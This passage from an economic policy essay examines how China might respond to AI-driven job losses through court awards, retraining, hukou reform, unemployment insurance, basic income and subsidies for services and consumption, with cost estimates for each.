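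The penalty matters less if few workers claim it. Stephen G. cites commenters on the question-and-answer site Zhihu who argue that most workers avoid arbitration because it is tedious and a record of it could put off future employers. If only one clerk in five makes a claim, the expected penalty falls from 40,000 to 8,000 yuan, or one month's pay. Firms can also let contracts expire, leave posts unfilled or use agency workers.

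Tang, Xiao and Luo (2024), in *Do robots sharpen labour lawsuits in developing countries?*, found that labour lawsuits increased in Chinese cities with more robots between 2007 and 2019, and attributed the increase to firms that dismissed workers or cut their pay or insurance. Publicity could encourage more claims. Jiang Xiaotong, who represented the Hangzhou supervisor, told the New York Times (republished by The Star) that people have become far more willing to use the law since the court designated the case as a model for others.

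The main objection is that firms will hire fewer permanent staff if dismissing them costs more. That is a real risk, especially as employers already use more flexible workers when they adopt AI. But a firm that offers a reasonable transfer or training avoids the double payment, so the rulings mostly raise costs for employers that do neither. The rulings are too recent to show an effect on hiring.

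They also do little for people at the start of their careers, because a court cannot award severance for a job that a firm never advertised. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes Elowen Wu, an economics graduate who began an internship at an AI start-up in Anhui in June and was shocked by how advanced the tools had become.

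### Training, hiring subsidies and easier hukou rules

The jobs that the productivity and reinstatement effects create may be in another city or need other skills. Training and easier movement between cities help people take these jobs, but don't raise net labour demand by themselves.

The government's five-year employment plan includes a skills scheme for a million young people and about a million internships, according to the World Economic Forum's *Lessons from Chinese business leaders about integrating AI in the workplace*. The article explains that internships may matter more than courses because junior employees learn how clients behave and how to correct mistakes by doing routine work. If software does that work, beginners lose a way to develop judgement that a certificate can't adequately replace.

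China has already tried retraining on a large scale. State-owned firms laid off tens of millions of workers around the end of the 1990s, and cities ran courses for them. *Has Training Helped Employ Xiagang in China?* (Bidani, Goh and O'Leary, 2002) compared laid-off workers (*xiagang*) who took such courses with similar workers who did not. Training helped people find jobs in Wuhan but had little effect in Shenyang. One likely reason is that Shenyang, in the north-eastern rust belt, had fewer jobs for trainees to take. If so, training helps least in the cities that have lost the most jobs.

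Hiring subsidies have a similar weakness. Stephen G. cites a 2023 finding that Chinese firms employed more people when they received a subsidy, but that the gains reversed a year later. He also quotes a Zhihu user whose company every year hires hundreds of graduates it doesn't need, most of whom leave or lose their jobs within about a year.

Support for coal workers appears to have worked better. Between 2016 and 2020, the central government committed 100 billion yuan to help an estimated 1.3 million people who lost coal jobs, or about 77,000 yuan each. It expected local governments to add similar sums. In Wuhai, a mining city in Inner Mongolia, the money paid for early retirement, severance and overdue wages, while the city attracted chemical plants. By 2020, the chemical industry employed more people there than coal, and there were no reports of petitions.

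Stephen G. doubts that China could repeat this for AI, because local governments are deep in debt and some have struggled to pay their own staff. The cost looks more manageable for the central government. Supporting 10 million displaced workers at 77,000 yuan each would cost 770 billion yuan, or about 0.5% of one year's GDP. It would be harder to find new employers, because AI could affect many industries at once, whereas Wuhai only had to replace one.

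Looser hukou rules would let displaced migrants move to where the jobs are and bring their families. The closest evidence is a study of trade, Yuan Zi's *Trade Liberalization and the Great Labor Reallocation*, which found that when China cut tariffs on imported inputs, workers moved towards the regions that benefited, and moved more where hukou rules were looser. Automation also raises demand for labour in some places and lowers it in others, so looser rules should help in the same way.

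Locals may object that newcomers crowd schools and compete for jobs. Competition for jobs matters less in cities that are short of workers, but school places cost money, which is one reason the largest cities have kept their restrictions. Reform could also raise a city's unemployment rate even if no more jobs disappeared. For example, a migrant welder who can claim benefits in Dongguan may stay and register as unemployed instead of going home to farm the family's land.

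### Unemployment insurance and a basic income

Income support helps displaced workers keep spending, so that shops and restaurants don't lose customers and cut jobs as well. It does not act directly on any of the three effects.

China's unemployment insurance reaches only some of the people who would need it. It covered about 245 million people in 2024, roughly half of those working in towns and cities. At the end of 2023, about 3.5 million people were drawing the benefit, or about one in seven of the roughly 25 million urban unemployed implied by a surveyed rate of around 5%. Graduates looking for a first job have not paid in, and many couriers and drivers have no employer to enrol them.

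The benefit is also low. Each province sets it above the local subsistence allowance and below the minimum wage. If the minimum wage is 2,500 yuan a month and the benefit is 90% of that, a claimant receives 2,250 yuan. That is 28% of the pay of a clerk earning 8,000 yuan and 9% of the Hangzhou supervisor's 25,000. Payments last up to 12 months for people with less than five years of contributions and up to 24 months for those with ten years or more.

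Liu Qingfeng, founder of the AI company iFlytek and a deputy to the National People's Congress, has called for special unemployment insurance for workers in the jobs most vulnerable to AI. He also proposed, according to Stephen G., a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs and a monitoring system in which heavy users of AI would report the jobs it replaces. He wants to test the system in the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas, where many exporters are based.

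Separate insurance for AI needs a way to decide who lost a job to AI. Fei Zhaojun, the Beijing programmer, could not prove whether he lost his job because of AI or weak sales, and his employer had reasons not to say. Two programmers laid off from the same office might receive different amounts because one manager mentioned AI in an email. A larger benefit for everyone who loses work would avoid the need to determine the cause, and it would also cover people at firms that closed because a competitor automated. Liu's reporting system would be useful even without the insurance.

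According to Scanlon, the labour economist Cai Fang argued in February 2026 that AI will match or exceed human intelligence in the not-too-distant future and will increasingly replace all human jobs. He therefore wants China to raise social spending and explore a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

In the task model, his argument depends on how far automation goes. As long as people keep a good share of tasks, wages can spread income widely, and temporary support is enough. As that share approaches zero, almost all income goes to the owners of machines, and neither training nor easier hukou rules would let people earn a living from work.

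A basic income would be very expensive before that point. Paying 1.4 billion people 500 yuan a month, too little to live on in a Chinese city, would cost 8.4 trillion yuan a year, or about 6% of GDP. Paying 2,250 yuan a month to all 25 million urban unemployed would cost about 675 billion yuan a year, or 0.5% of GDP, and about 1% if automation doubled their number. Paying only the unemployed gives each displaced worker more than four times as much for far less money, so it is the better choice as long as most people can still find jobs.

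More generous unemployment benefits would probably do little to discourage people in China from looking for work, because the benefits are below the minimum wage and have a time limit. Funding is a bigger problem, because employers and workers pay for unemployment insurance through a percentage of wages. If automation shrinks the wage bill, contributions fall just as more people claim. Lin Ling and colleagues found that pension funds took in less where robots spread. The central government would have to make up the difference from other taxes, perhaps on profits.

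### Services that people would buy more of

Cai Fang also wants to raise demand for labour. At the 2026 Bund Summit in Shanghai, he called for support for sectors with elastic demand and low labour productivity, such as services, according to Yicai Global. Elastic demand strengthens the productivity effect, and serving the extra customers takes many workers where productivity is low.

Suppose a city has 10,000 home carers for the elderly, each providing care worth 80,000 yuan a year, and the government pays 10% of the price. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, families buy 15% more care and the city needs 1,500 more carers. The subsidy costs 92 million yuan a year, or about 61,000 yuan for each new job. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would create only 500 jobs, at 168,000 yuan each. A year of unemployment benefit at 2,250 yuan a month costs 27,000 yuan, which is less than the subsidy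 for each new job, but the subsidy also provides care.

In February, Cai also suggested subsidies for "Baumol jobs" and for businesses with nostalgic value, such as physical bookshops. Baumol jobs, named after the economist William Baumol, are those where productivity hardly rises, such as playing in a string quartet, so the work becomes more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. These subsidies are a weaker way to create many jobs, because demand for concerts and bookshops may not rise much in response. The cost per job could therefore be closer to 168,000 yuan than to 61,000.

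AI and robots could take over service jobs too. Robots already serve food in some Chinese restaurants and deliver room service in some hotels. But CICC and the ILO expect people to still do most of the work in hotels and restaurants in 2050, and care is probably hard to automate because it involves lifting and comforting people in homes that all differ. Pay is a more immediate worry, because a translator who became a carer would probably earn less.

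The government can also encourage spending in general, which helps when firms are short of customers, as Chinese service companies were in November 2026. In 2025, the central government put 300 billion yuan into subsidies for people who traded in old cars, appliances and electronics for new ones. More orders protect factory jobs, but these goods come from the industries with the most robots, so each yuan creates fewer jobs as factories automate. Some buyers also use the subsidy for a purchase they would have made the next year anyway.

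Shopping coupons can cover services as well. In *Stimulating Consumption at Low Budget*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found that when a Chinese local government issued digital coupons during the pandemic, each yuan of subsidy led to more than three yuan of extra spending. The effect was this large partly because people had to spend a minimum amount to use a coupon. Coupons for restaurants, repairs or care would probably support more jobs per yuan than subsidies for refrigerators.

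### How soon each policy could help

If large losses came within a few years, the speed of a policy would matter as much as its design.

| Time to take effect | Policies | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months | Withholding permits, ending robot subsidies, raising unemployment benefits, issuing coupons | Officials can use existing powers and payment systems |
| One to three years | Court awards, short courses, subsidised care | Cases pass through several stages, and services need trained staff |
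| Several years or more | Robot tax, easier hukou in the largest cities, basic income | New laws, new school places and a large new source of revenue |

Among the fast policies, only benefits and coupons would do much about job losses from office AI, because an insurer needs no permit to use a chatbot and robot subsidies don't apply to chatbots. China expanded benefits quickly in 2020, when it introduced a temporary allowance for unemployed people who had used up their benefit or had paid in for less than a year.

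Court awards come too late to help dismissed workers with immediate expenses such as rent. The Beijing firm dismissed its map data collector in late 2024, and officials publicised his victory a year later. In Yantai, the company told the cashier in September 2024 that the job was ending, and the court announced the case in November 2026. The threat of an award can work sooner, because employers may change their plans as soon as they hear about the rulings.

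Some policies take time to work, so they would have to start before jobs are lost. A courier who joins the unemployment insurance scheme today can't claim for a year, and a new carer needs training before looking after patients. The government could start enrolling couriers and training carers now at little cost, and both would still be useful if job losses turned out to be small.
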